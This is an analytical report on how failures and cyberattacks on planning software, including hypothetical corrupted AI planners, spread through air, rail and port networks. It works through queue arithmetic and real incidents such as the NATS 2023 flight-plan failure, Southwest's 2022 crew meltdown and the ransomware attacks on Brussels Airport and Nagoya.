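Supporters of AI planning can argue that a corrupted planner is harmless because its output has to pass a protection system. On a modern railway in normal operation, this is largely right as far as collisions go. The relationship is a simple product:

M = R × P

A train moves only if the planner requests the movement and the interlocking allows it. An attacker who controls the planner's requests can ask for any movement, but cannot get one that the interlocking does not allow.

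The same formula shows that protection does not prevent delay. If the planner requests no movements, R is 0 and no train runs, even if the signalling works correctly. A subtler attacker could fill the passing places on a single-track line with trains that face each other. The interlocking would hold them all at red signals, and staff would have to back some of them out to reopen the line.

How well the argument holds for collisions depends on whether equipment or people provide the protection. To illustrate with invented figures, if an interlocking wrongly allowed one conflicting request in 100 million and a corrupted planner made 1,000 such requests a day, one would get through about every 270 years. If people checked the requests instead and missed one in 10,000, one would get through about every ten days. Not every missed conflict ends in a collision, but a planner that creates many conflicts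 is more dangerous where people provide the protection, as in air traffic control or on a railway whose signals have failed.

Protection systems also miss dangers they do not measure. On 15 November 2025 an explosion broke a rail in eastern Poland, and 11 trains ran over the damaged section, according to UA.News' *11 trains passed damaged tracks after explosion in Poland*. The next morning a driver reported rough running. The rules required the dispatcher to order caution or a lower speed and to notify crews in writing, but he only told the next driver about the report. That driver braked but still passed over the gap, which had grown to 1.16 metres. A corrupted planner that kept sending trains down such a line would be dangerous even if the interlocking kept them apart.

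The argument is weakest where planning and protection share equipment, because one fault can then disable both. If the planning software and the signalling used the same data network, a failure of that network would probably still stop the trains safely, but staff would lose the software they need to deal with the disruption.

A shared supplier could create a more serious problem. If one company updated both the planner and the interlocking through the same system, an intruder in that system might be able to change both, so that the planner requested a dangerous movement and the interlocking allowed it. None of the three disruptions came close to this. The likelihood depends on how strictly the supplier and the railway keep the two products separate, which passengers and even dispatchers cannot see.

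## How does one failure spread across a network?

A failure spreads because the traffic it stops has to move later, and because late vehicles and crews carry the delay to places where nothing went wrong. The disruption can therefore last much longer than the fault. The best evidence comes from two breakdowns involving conventional software, at Britain's air traffic service in 2023 and at the American carrier Southwest Airlines in 2022. Neither involved AI or an attack. For railways and ports, this section relies mostly on arithmetic and reasoning.

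### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose an airport can handle 46 take-offs and landings an hour, and airlines have scheduled 40. A fault cuts its capacity to 20 for three hours. Each hour, 20 flights fail to get a place on the runway, so the backlog grows to 60. When capacity returns, the airport can handle only 6 flights an hour on top of the 40 that keep coming, and it needs 10 hours to clear the queue. In general:

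backlog = (demand − reduced capacity) × duration

recovery time = backlog / (normal capacity − demand)

The same fault does much less harm on a quieter day and much more on a busier one.

| Scheduled flights per hour | Backlog after 3 hours | Time to clear it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36 flights | 2.6 hours | 100 hours |
| 40 | 60 flights | 10 hours | 390 hours |
| 44 | 72 flights | 36 hours | 1,404 hours |

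The total is the sum of every flight's waiting time. Because the queue grows and shrinks at steady rates, the total is half the largest backlog multiplied by the time from the start of the fault to the end of the queue. With 40 flights an hour, that is half of 60 flights × 13 hours, or 390 hours.

Going from 40 flights an hour to 44 adds only 12 flights to the backlog but more than triples the recovery time, because spare capacity falls from 6 flights an hour to 2. Real airports are quieter at night, so a queue would rarely last 36 hours. An attacker who can choose the day can still cause much more delay by choosing a busy one, since the same three-hour outage causes nearly four times as much delay with 40 flights an hour as with 32.

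### Can a better scheduler make recovery slower?

One purpose of better planning software is to fit more traffic onto the same runway or track. Suppose an AI scheduler spaces aircraft more efficiently and raises the airport's normal capacity from 46 to 48 flights an hour. If airlines keep flying 40 an hour, the backlog of 60 flights clears in 7.5 hours instead of 10. If the airport sells the two extra hourly slots, demand rises to 42, the backlog reaches 66 and recovery takes 11 hours.

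The airport may still be right to sell the extra slots, because they add 32 flights over a 16-hour day and three-hour outages are rare. But managers who see only the daily gain may not notice that the extra flights also make delays last longer after an outage.

The same kind of software can shorten recovery by helping staff decide which flights to cancel. If airlines cancel 30 of the 60 waiting flights, the original queue clears in 5 hours. Choosing the right 30 is difficult because cancelling a flight to Madrid also removes the aircraft for the return flight. A program can compare far more combinations than a person can in the time available.

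Planning can also allow for forecasts that turn out wrong. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, trained a model to forecast the capacity of 30 large American airports over the next 12 hours. The forecast is a set of possible capacities with a probability for each, and a conventional planner would choose the ground delays with the lowest expected cost under those probabilities. Theirs considers every probability distribution P within a chosen distance of the forecast P̂, and prepares for the worst of them:

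choose x to minimise the largest value of E_P[cost(x, ξ)] over all P near P̂

Here x is the plan of ground delays, ξ is the capacity that the airports turn out to have, and E_P is the expected value under P. In a computer experiment, when capacities differed from the forecast, this planner did up to 15.6% better on cost than one that relied on the forecast. The figure does not measure recovery time. But if the planner allows for too wide a range of errors, it will hold flights on the ground for capacity shortages that never happen.

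### What carries the delay

Delay propagation is the spread of delay through things that several services share. An aircraft may fly five times in a day, and a train that reaches its terminus late usually forms a late departure in the other direction. Each stop has some slack, meaning time beyond the minimum needed to turn the vehicle round:

next delay = delay − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)

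If an aircraft has five flights to make, starts the first 90 minutes late and has 15 minutes of slack at each stop, the flights leave 90, 75, 60, 45 and 30 minutes late, 300 minutes in total. If a scheduler cuts the slack to 5 minutes to get more flying out of each aircraft, the total rises to 400 minutes.

Limits on crew duty hours, which don't extend when flights run late, can turn a delay into a cancellation. Suppose the rules allow a crew 13 hours on duty and its schedule takes 11.5. A 90-minute delay uses up the margin. If the delay grows by a few more minutes, the crew can't legally operate the last flight, so the airline must find another crew or cancel. If it cancels, the aircraft spends the night in the wrong city and misses its first flight the next morning.

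Delays spread at gates and junctions between services that share no vehicles or crews. When an aircraft waits at its gate for a pilot, an arriving flight that needs the gate has to wait on the taxiway. A late train that takes another train's turn at a junction can delay a whole line that had been running on time.

Disruption spreads more slowly through ports because a container yard absorbs the first part of it. For example, a yard might have 10,000 spaces and hold 7,000 containers, with ships bringing in 1,500 a day and trucks and trains taking away as many. If the gate software fails and nothing can leave by land, the yard fills in two days and working cranes have to stop unloading. Work slows down before then because staff must move more containers to reach the ones underneath.

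A ship that has to wait for a berth will reach its next port late unless it makes up the time at sea. To recover 10 hours over 1,000 nautical miles, a ship that planned to sail at 16 knots has to sail at 19, which burns more fuel.

### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023 NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over Britain, lost the software that processes flight plans. The fullest account is the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel of four outsiders. The software takes each plan from EUROCONTROL, finds the part of the route inside British airspace and passes it to the controllers' workstations. It failed as follows:

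1. At 08:32 the software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan followed the international rules. EUROCONTROL had added extra waypoints, the named points that define a route, as it routinely does.
2. The software found where the flight would enter British airspace and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
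3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. That code was in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software shut itself off from the controllers' system to avoid sending them false data.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have helped if a machine had broken. But it ran the same program, so one unusual input stopped both systems in a common-cause failure.

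The program had handled more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination. NATS had specified that it must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement in the code. According to an addendum to the review, the 2018 version would have set the plan aside for staff to handle and carried on with the others. The supplier largely rewrote the program in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible, without NATS knowing.

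The software processes about 800 flight plans an hour on a busy day, but staff could enter only about 60 by hand. Flights continued at first because the controllers' system held data for the next four hours. Flow managers limited traffic across British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00. They lowered the limit to 60 at about 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00.

Engineers tried restarting the software, but the faulty message stayed at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. It was a public holiday, so the specialist who could do a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the supplier only after four hours. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

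The fault lasted just under six hours and affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 were booked on cancelled flights, 95,000 had delays of over three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. These are estimates based on how far delays exceeded the average for earlier that month, because the airlines refused to share their passenger lists. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reported safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

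Bristol Airport recorded the last delays and cancellations from displaced crews and aircraft on 4 September, a week later. Airspace restrictions had ended by the first evening, so the queue formula does not account for these delays. Airlines had cleared the queue by cancelling flights, and the passengers on those flights still needed seats. If an airline cancels ten flights with 180 people each, and its later flights have 9 empty seats each, it needs 200 flights to carry everyone. Few seats were empty in late August, and the panel reports that alternative flights filled up very quickly.

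### Southwest loses track of its crews

Unlike the software in Britain, which stopped, Southwest's software kept running but still could not help. A winter storm reached Denver, the airline's largest station, on 21 December 2022, and then Chicago Midway, its second largest. Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver for a day and a half, and at Midway for about as long. A quarter of the airline's flight crews are based at those two airports, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the testimony of its chief operating officer to a Senate committee (Watterson, 2023).

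Most crews work three days at a time, moving around the country. If a crew cannot leave Denver on Thursday, it will miss its Friday flight, even if that flight is between two cities with clear skies. Schedulers can send a reserve crew, but they must first know where each crew member is. Watterson says that by 24 December the weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem.

Many cancellations came shortly before departure, and each one disrupted the crew's schedules. Schedulers had to make many corrections by hand and fell behind. The crew software then worked from outdated records, so it could not match available crews to the flights that needed them.

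This was also a queue, but of crew schedules rather than aircraft. If cancellations break 300 schedules an hour and staff can repair only 200, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. Crews without a valid schedule then cause more cancellations, which break more schedules. The backlog shrinks only when schedules break more slowly than staff can repair them.

On 26 December, Southwest finally decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. That left about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000 (Southwest Airlines, 2023). With fewer flights to staff, it moved crews and aircraft back into position and resumed a normal schedule on 30 December.

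Murray (2023), the head of the pilots' union, who also testified for *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, describes a further weakness. One program rearranged aircraft and passengers largely without accounting for crews, while another assigned the crews, and their plans could conflict. Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, some on routes whose passengers it had just stranded. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. Murray adds that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble, which suggests that how Southwest used it mattered as much as the program itself.

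The two men disagree about the causes and the response. Watterson emphasises that the storm was worse than forecast, while Murray blames years of neglect and points to October 2021, when storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations in a similar way. Watterson regards the three-day reduction as a success, but Murray says that Southwest cancelled flights without checking which ones had crews and so disrupted even more schedules. Both may be right about the reduction, because cancelling more flights than necessary can still restore normal service sooner than carrying on.

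Both had an interest to defend, one as an executive of the airline and the other as the leader of a union that negotiates with it, but they agree that crew scheduling could not keep up with the cancellations. The airline's own review, which drew on an assessment by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reached the same conclusion. No government investigation has confirmed it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty for the airline's treatment of passengers, and the department closed its inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without a finding. The order counts over 16,900 cancelled or significantly delayed flights and more than two million affected passengers. Murray counts 16,700 cancellations.

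Southwest has since bought better rescheduling software, including an upgrade that works through a backlog of broken crew schedules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) excuses the airline from paying the last $11 million of its fine because it had invested $112.4 million in its operations centre, partly in programs that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, Southwest rose from sixth to third among the ten largest American airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed.

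The department attributes the improvement to the investment. That only weakly supports the case for better rescheduling, because the rankings mostly reflect ordinary days and depend on how rivals perform. Southwest had also bought de-icing trucks and changed how its departments work together. Only another storm of that size would show whether the new software can handle one.

### When many companies run the same program

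Shared software can make unconnected organisations fail at the same moment, whereas the NATS and Southwest failures each began in one organisation and then affected others. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Airlines, hospitals and banks had outages that morning. Most American airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta took longer, partly because its crew-tracking software, much like Southwest's, could not process so many changes.

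CrowdStrike's product is security software with no role in planning traffic. An operator could therefore keep its scheduler well isolated from other companies' schedulers and still lose it to a fault in ordinary antivirus software on the computers that run it.

### The first hour, day and week

The table shows how a large failure would probably develop. "Observed" means it happened in a real disruption, and "inferred" means it follows from how the sector works.

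| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Controllers use stored data while engineers try to restart the software. Airlines notice little. (Observed, Britain 2023) | Flow managers restrict traffic, airlines cancel flights, and hotels fill up. (Observed, Britain 2023) | Crews and aircraft in the wrong places cause more cancellations. (Observed, Britain 2023 and Southwest 2022) |
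| Rail | If only the planning system fails, trains follow the timetable and staff settle conflicts by hand. (Inferred) If the train radio fails, trains stop. (Observed, Germany 2026) | Trains and drivers end the day in the wrong places. (Inferred) Many freight trains are still standing the next morning. (Observed, Germany 2026) | Passenger services return to normal before freight does. (Inferred) |
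| Ports | Cranes finish the jobs they already have, and trucks begin to queue. (Inferred) | Container handling stops, as it did after the 2023 ransomware attack on Nagoya in Japan. (Observed) The yard starts to fill. (Inferred) | Ships wait, skip the port or reach the next one late. (Inferred) |

Operators can easily waste the first hour after a failure, before delays become widespread. In Britain the duty engineering manager warned the control centres' supervisors after 51 minutes, and the travel company TUI noticed widespread delays after 92. NATS told EUROCONTROL after more than two hours, and a group of regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. An airline that knows early can cancel flights while passengers are still at home and crews are still at their bases. If Southwest had cut its schedule on 23 December instead of the 27th, it would presumably have had far fewer broken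 crew schedules to repair.

A corrupted planning system would probably make the first hour even quieter, because it would not trigger the kind of alarm that NATS received. This part is inferred. Staff might first notice a queue too long for the weather to explain, and by then aircraft and crews would already be out of place.

Operators would then need rescheduling software to restore their schedules, but they might no longer be able to trust it. Without it, they would have to repair the schedules by hand, as Southwest's staff did, and they would have the most to repair after a winter storm.

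## How much traffic can staff handle when the software is down?

Staff can replace some software almost fully for a few days, but they can barely replace other software. In September 2025 Brussels Airport kept about 85% of its weekend departures after an attack disabled its check-in software. In July 2023 the port of Nagoya in Japan closed its gates to trucks for two and a half days. When Britain's flight-planning software failed in 2023, staff could enter plans by hand at only 7.5% of the software's rate on a busy day.

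The attacks on Brussels, Nagoya and two large port operators hit conventional software, not AI planners. An operator that loses an AI planner will also have to rely on people and simpler tools, so the same limits apply.

### Fallback as a capacity

Managers can measure fallback operation by the share of normal traffic that staff can handle, the time they need to get started, and how long they can keep going. Adding the first two to the earlier backlog formula gives:

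backlog = D × s + D × (1 − f) × (T − s)

Here D is the normal traffic per hour, T is the length of the outage in hours, s is the time before manual work starts, and f is the share of normal traffic that staff then handle.

Suppose a terminal normally hands 100 containers an hour to trucks and loses its software for 48 hours. Staff take 6 hours to organise themselves, and then they work at half the normal rate. The backlog is 600 containers from the first 6 hours and 2,100 from the other 42, for a total of 2,700. If staff started immediately, it would fall only to 2,400, but if they started after 6 hours and worked at a quarter of the normal rate, it would rise to 3,750. The starting time matters much more in an 8-hour outage, where starting immediately cuts the backlog from 700 to 400.

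In practice f changes from day to day. Staff get faster as they work out a routine, but people who came in on their days off eventually have to go home.

### Handwritten bag tags in Brussels

At many airports, airlines share check-in desks, so one desk may serve several airlines in a day. MUSE, software made by the American company Collins Aerospace, lets airlines share desks and self-service kiosks, which saves money, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attack that downed airport systems confirmed as ransomware* (2025). But if MUSE fails, desk staff may be unable to reach an airline's booking system even though that system is still working.

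Attackers disabled MUSE at several European airports on the evening of Friday 19 September 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed the following Monday that they had used ransomware. *Lessons From the European Airports Ransomware Attack* (Pérez-Alonso, 2025) describes agents checking passengers' details manually, writing out bag tags and coordinating gate changes by two-way radio. The newspaper Dawn reported that RTX, Collins's parent company, said manual check-in could mitigate the problem.

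Processing passengers manually takes a lot of staff. About 35,000 passengers were due to leave Brussels on the Saturday, according to The Brussels Times' *Massive cyber attack leads to flight cancellations at Brussels Airport*. If the manual procedure added one minute per passenger, the airport would need about 583 extra hours of work that day, or about 73 eight-hour shifts.

The airport therefore tried to keep passengers away from the desks, using online check-in, self bag-drop machines and extra staff from companies across the airport (Travel Tomorrow, 2025). This makes the share of flights that ran, 85%, a poor guide to how fast the desks were working. Suppose 60 of every 100 passengers normally use a desk, and the alternatives cut that to 35. With 85% of flights running, about 30 passengers would come to the desks for every 60 who normally do, so staff could cope at half their usual speed.

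Reports of the number of cancelled flights differ widely. These are the most consistent figures for departures from Brussels:

| Day | Departures cancelled | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 20 September | 25 of 234 | 11% |
| Sunday 21 September | 50 of 257 | 19% |
| Monday 22 September | About 40 | About 15% |
| Tuesday 23 September | Number not given | 9% |

The weekend figures add up to 75 cancellations out of 491 departures, or 15%, which agrees with the airport's statement that 85% would fly. *44 flights cancelled or diverted at Brussels Airport after cyberattack* (2025) has a lower figure for Sunday, 38 cancellations and 6 diversions, because Belga counted earlier. Travel Tomorrow presents that total of 44 as the figure for the whole weekend, although its own daily figures add up to more.

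DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) gives a much higher figure for Sunday, 140 of 276 departures cancelled. That is almost exactly the half that the airport had asked airlines to cancel, so DW probably reported the request as the result. Airlines avoided many of the requested cancellations because the airport and its partners spread flights out with planned delays and found more staff.

Some totals also include cancelled arrivals. The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* reports 13 on Saturday and 35 on Sunday, and Riskline's *Flight Disruptions at Brussels, London, Berlin and Dublin Airports Following Cyberattack* reports 23 on Monday. Including these arrivals, Brussels had 186 cancelled flights in three days. Pérez-Alonso's total of "at least 217" for all the affected airports is probably well below the final number, because cancellations at Brussels continued until 28 September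 (Brussels Airport, 2025).

The falling share after Sunday suggests that fallback can improve during a crisis. Practice may have helped, but the airport also installed new servers and 500 workstations, according to The Brussels Times' *No more cancellations expected at Brussels Airport on Monday* (2025). It also brought forward a replacement check-in system planned for November, so it is unclear from the figures how much faster the staff became.

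### Why did Brussels cancel more than other airports?

Airport size does not explain why some airports were disrupted more than others. DW reported that the aviation data company Cirium counted 228 scheduled departures at Brussels on the Saturday and 226 at Berlin. Yet Airways' *Cyberattack Cripples European Airports* describes no large-scale cancellations at Berlin and very few at Heathrow. Dublin ran mostly as normal, and some airlines there issued bag tags by hand, according to Travel Market Report's *Brussels Airport Still Facing Delays After Cyberattack*.

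A plausible explanation is that the other airports, or the airlines using them, had backup systems that worked without MUSE, though the published accounts do not establish this. Damage to equipment is a weaker explanation. DW cites a BBC report of an internal memo warning that the attack might have corrupted more than 1,000 computers at Heathrow, where most repairs had to be done in person, but Heathrow said that the vast majority of flights had continued.

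Brussels may have relied on MUSE for a larger share of its desks. It may also have been readier to cancel flights in advance, which saves passengers from queuing for a flight that won't leave but makes the cancellation figures look worse. Airlines at the same airport also made different choices. Brussels Airlines cancelled no departures from Brussels on Saturday, but delayed its long-haul flights to space them out. To tell whether backups made the difference, an investigator would need to know how many desks at each airport depended on MUSE and how many passengers an hour staff could check in without it.

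The attack cost others more than it cost RTX, the supplier, which told investors that its finances were not materially affected. Airlines had to rebook or refund passengers, and airports had to find staff. A supplier in that position has less reason than its customers to pay for a good fallback.

### Nagoya works its ships from paper

Nagoya's five container terminals share one terminal operating system, which also controls the gates. The system stopped at about 06:30 on 4 July 2023, and an hour later a ransom demand came out of its dedicated printer. Japan's transport ministry set up a committee to investigate, and the committee's final report gives an unusually detailed timeline.

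Staff closed the gates, so the port handled no trucks. At the quay, crane crews kept loading and unloading ships from printed lists. The work was slow and delayed 37 ships, some by about 24 hours, but reportedly no ship skipped the port. The ministry estimates that the closure affected about 20,000 containers. Toyota reportedly stopped work at four sites.

Paper probably worked better at the quay because ships need fewer separate decisions. A crew unloading a ship can follow one list in a fixed order. At the gate, each driver comes for a particular container, and someone has to check that the driver is allowed to take it and find out where it is. Similarly, the committee says staff can do the work of port software that handles one record per ship, but a terminal system handles so many container records that some terminals could not manage without it.

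The port's managers decided at 10:30 on the first morning to put recovery ahead of investigation. Engineers had all eight physical servers running by 02:00 the next day and had restored 45 virtual servers by noon. They then found 132 items of malware in the restored copies and did not finish removing them until 07:15 on 6 July. The port had kept backups for only three days, so there was no older, clean copy to use.

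A broken link between two parts of the system took another seven hours to fix. Staff then had to compare the computer's records with the containers in the yard, because the cranes had been moving containers without the software. The terminals reopened one by one from 15:00. The last reopened at 18:15, which was 59 hours and 45 minutes after the stoppage by the ministry's count. The operators paid no ransom, according to Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* (2023).

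The committee praises the paper operation but attributes it to a kind of luck, since the terminals still employed people who had done the job by hand before the software arrived. The port had a continuity plan for natural disasters but no plan for a system failure, and the committee found hardly any such plans at other Japanese terminals.

### Did Maersk really handle 80% by hand?

On 27 June 2017 the malware NotPetya spread through the computers of the Danish shipping group Maersk. According to Ti Insight, the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that Maersk had lost only 20% of its volume and handled the other 80% manually. He also described ten days with "no IT", iTnews reports in *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*.

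The 80% average cannot be the fallback capacity of a typical affected terminal. Maersk's chief executive told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). A terminal that moved nothing for two of the ten days would have needed to work at its normal rate for the other eight to average 80%. Pier 400, the largest cargo terminal in Los Angeles, was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

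Snabe's figure presumably covers the whole company, including terminals the malware didn't affect. Japan's transport ministry puts the number hit at 17. Maersk's ships also sailed normally throughout, so much of the cargo was already moving.

Maersk's employees improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, and goods gradually began to flow again. This shows that a company can build a fallback during a crisis, though Maersk's terminals took up to two days to get cargo moving. That delay is s in the formula above, and better preparation might have reduced it.

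Accounts of the recovery time differ because they measure different things. Snabe's ten days covered reinstalling 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. The chief executive said business returned to normal after two weeks. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which helped with the work, gives five weeks for rebuilding all of the company's technology. Customers could therefore see normal service about three weeks before the engineers had finished.

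Maersk first estimated the cost at $200–300 million, then narrowed this to $250–300 million in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. The narrower range works out to about $18–21 million a day over the two weeks of disruption. The company lost business and also paid for the improvised operation and the new computers.

DP World Australia's terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle had a problem much like Nagoya's in November 2023. The company, which manages about 40% of the goods entering and leaving the country, suspended operations for three days (Maritime Professional, *DP World Australia Back Online After Cyber Incident*, 2023). Crews could still unload ships, but trucks could not get in or out (The Conversation, *Major cyberattack on Australian ports suggests sabotage by a foreign state actor*). The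 company cleared a backlog of more than 30,000 containers by 20 November, a week after reopening (Rappler, *DP World says hackers stole Australian ports employee data*).

### Why the manual method gets worse over time

Operators often buy planning software so that fewer people can do the same work. Suppose 10 planners with software now do what 25 once did by hand. If the software fails and each of them works as fast as the old planners did, they can handle 40% of the traffic. If lack of practice makes them half as fast, they can handle 20%.

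Experience with the manual method disappears gradually as staff leave. If a tenth of those who remember it leave each year, about 35% remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Nagoya's success in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what the same port could do in 2040. It is also only one case, and the committee relied on the port operators' account instead of comparing experienced crews with inexperienced ones.

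Staff working manually need records they can read without the software, and these go out of date quickly. In the yard from the earlier example, which holds 7,000 containers and turns over 1,500 a day, a day-old printout lists about 1,500 containers that have left and omits about 1,500 that have arrived. It also gives the wrong place for any container moved within the yard since it was printed. Saving a new list every four hours would limit the first two errors to about 250 containers each.

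In a conventional yard, staff can rebuild the list by reading the numbers on the containers. Ten people taking 10 seconds per container would need about two hours to read 7,000 numbers, if they could see them all. This is much harder in an automated yard, where software decides where each container goes. Driverless cranes stack the containers close together in areas that people may not enter while the machines are running. Staff might have to shut down a whole block to look for one container, and then find that nobody on the shift knows how to operate the crane by hand. The attacks on Nagoya and DP World do not show how long such a search would take.

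Drills would replace some of these guesses with measurements. The Japanese committee recommends that terminals write procedures for working without the system, suited to the volume they handle, and regularly practise responding to an attack. It also records the objection that preparing to do everything by hand is unrealistic. That seems right for a large terminal, but it could still prepare to release medicines, refrigerated food and urgent factory parts by hand.

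A useful drill could be fairly small. Managers might switch off the software at one gate for four hours on a quiet day, note when the first truck leaves, and count the trucks after that. If the gate normally releases 100 containers an hour and staff manage 40, the drill delays 240 containers. The drill would probably overestimate how much traffic staff could handle in a real outage, because they would know the date in advance and have fresh printouts ready.

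### When nobody knows that it is time to switch

In Brussels, in Nagoya and at Maersk, the software stopped working and staff had to work without it. DP World chose to disconnect its network from the internet as a precaution after finding an intruder, and this caused much of the disruption. If planning software keeps running but its output is subtly wrong, staff may never start fallback operation.

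Even managers who suspect tampering may have good reason to leave the software on. If a corrupted planner wastes a share c of the normal traffic and staff can handle a share f by hand, switching to manual work saves traffic only when

c > 1 − f

Suppose the corrupted planner wastes 10% of normal traffic and staff can handle 60% by hand. During a three-day investigation, managers would lose the equivalent of 0.3 days of traffic by keeping the software running. They would lose 1.2 days, four times as much, by switching to manual work, even if their suspicion was correct. They should still switch if the bad plans are overloading controllers or crews, because safety then matters more than throughput.

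A poor fallback therefore helps an attacker who does only modest damage. If staff could handle 95% of traffic by hand, managers could reasonably switch the planner off whenever they thought it was reducing traffic by more than 5%. Specialists who use an advisory system such as the FAA's SMART should be able to handle close to that share without it, as long as they still know how to plan by hand. To preserve that ability, the FAA would have to keep teaching the older methods to people who have only ever worked with the tool's recommendations.

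## Who could mount such an attack, and has it happened?

None of the transport attacks below shows any sign of having corrupted an AI planner's decisions. Attackers have repeatedly broken into the computers of railways and their suppliers, but mostly reached ticketing and office systems. In Belarus in 2022, hackers claimed to have disabled equipment that controls trains, but outsiders could not verify the claim.

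This record is weak evidence that AI planners are safe, partly because attackers have had few of them to target. The FAA's SMART began work only in September 2026, and Germany's automated traffic management system is not due until 2029.

Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion, and a corrupted schedule could be even harder to detect. Spanish police arrested a suspected hacker in Ciudad Real in November 2026 and found that many public bodies and companies had not detected his access to their systems, according to Europa Press' *Detenido en Ciudad Real un hacker que lanzó un ciberataque al Ayuntamiento*.

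Even an obvious failure can have an unclear cause. On 26 January 2026, a fault at a Barcelona control centre stopped all of Catalonia's suburban and regional trains twice in less than two hours. Diari Catalunya's *New Rodalies chaos with two total collapses in less than two hours* reports that Spain's transport minister did not rule out a cyberattack but had no conclusions at the time.

### How far attackers have got

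The simplest attacks don't require breaking into the operator's computers. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods an online service with requests until real customers cannot get through. One such attack disrupted Deutsche Bahn's ticketing and timetable information in February 2026, according to *Deutsche Bahn says cyberattack hit ticket and info systems* (Connor, 2026).

An intruder got further in Spain on 24 September 2026, reaching ticketing systems at Renfe, the national train operator. The intruder got in through compromised servers at Adif, the separate company that manages the tracks (Bustos, 2026, *Renfe amplía el alcance del ciberataque vinculado a Adif*). Renfe first said that the intruder had obtained mainly names and email addresses, but later said that identity numbers and encrypted passwords might also have been taken. Trains ran normally, and Adif sources told laSexta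 that the attack had not affected any system used to run them (*Renfe desvela un ciberataque con origen en Adif*). Police arrested a suspect in October, according to Infobae's *Detenido el presunto autor del ciberataque a los sistemas de Renfe* (2026).

AI planners also take data from other organisations, so an intruder might reach one by a similar route.

An attack on 23 March 2025 took down the website and app of Ukraine's state railway, and staff needed 89 hours to restore them. The railway had sold 86% of its tickets online the year before, so long queues formed at stations. Freight staff switched to paper documents, according to The Record's *Ukraine’s state railway restores online ticket sales after major cyberattack*. Yet 96% of trains arrived on time over those four days. The railway's deputy head told The Kyiv Independent (*'89 hours of non-stop work'*, 2025) that the attackers had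 obviously wanted to stop the trains, but the railway had released no technical details to support this interpretation.

Attackers can also reach many operators through one supplier, as they did with the airport check-in software made by Collins Aerospace. INIT Cloud Solutions, which runs a German ticketing platform, isolated its systems after finding "irregularities" in them on 25 November 2026. Ticket apps in Berlin, Dresden, Mainz and elsewhere were disrupted for nearly a week, according to *German public transportation apps disrupted for week after suspected cyberattack* (Antoniuk, 2026). INIT confirmed a security incident but did not disclose its nature, so an attack is only suspected.

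The Danish stoppage of 29 October 2022 also began at a supplier, but the software that failed was one that drivers needed to run trains:

1. Criminals broke into a computer environment that the supplier, Supeo, used for testing software.
2. Supeo shut down its servers in response.
3. This disabled an app that gave drivers speed limits and information about track works.
4. Drivers had to stop, and all trains run by DSB, the country's largest train operator, stood still for several hours.

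Kovacs's *Cyberattack Causes Trains to Stop in Denmark* describes the app's role. Euronews' *Danish train standstill on Saturday caused by cyber attack* (2022) reports that DSB's head of security called the attack "economic crime" and said it had not targeted DSB or the infrastructure. In ERA's *Josef Doppelbauer* (2023), the head of the EU's railway agency cites the case as an example of how an attack on a small supplier can affect the whole network.

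The Danish attackers apparently reached only a test environment, but they stopped far more trains than the attackers in Ukraine did. This was because Danish drivers needed the app to run trains, while Ukrainian trains could run without online ticket sales. An operator that introduces an AI planner therefore needs to know whether trains could still run if the supplier switched it off.

### What happened in Belarus

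The Belarusian attacks may have come closest to control equipment. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered in Belarus before invading Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans, a group that opposes the Belarusian government, encrypted servers, databases and workstations at the state railway. The group offered to restore them if the government released 50 political prisoners and Russian troops left. The attack affected ticketing, scheduling and freight services, according to TWZ's *Cyberattack Targets Belarus’ Rail Network To Slow Flood Of Russian Forces*. The Record's *Cyber Partisans hacktivists claim credit for cyberattack on Belarusian Railways* reports that the hackers said they had spared "automation and security systems" for safety reasons.

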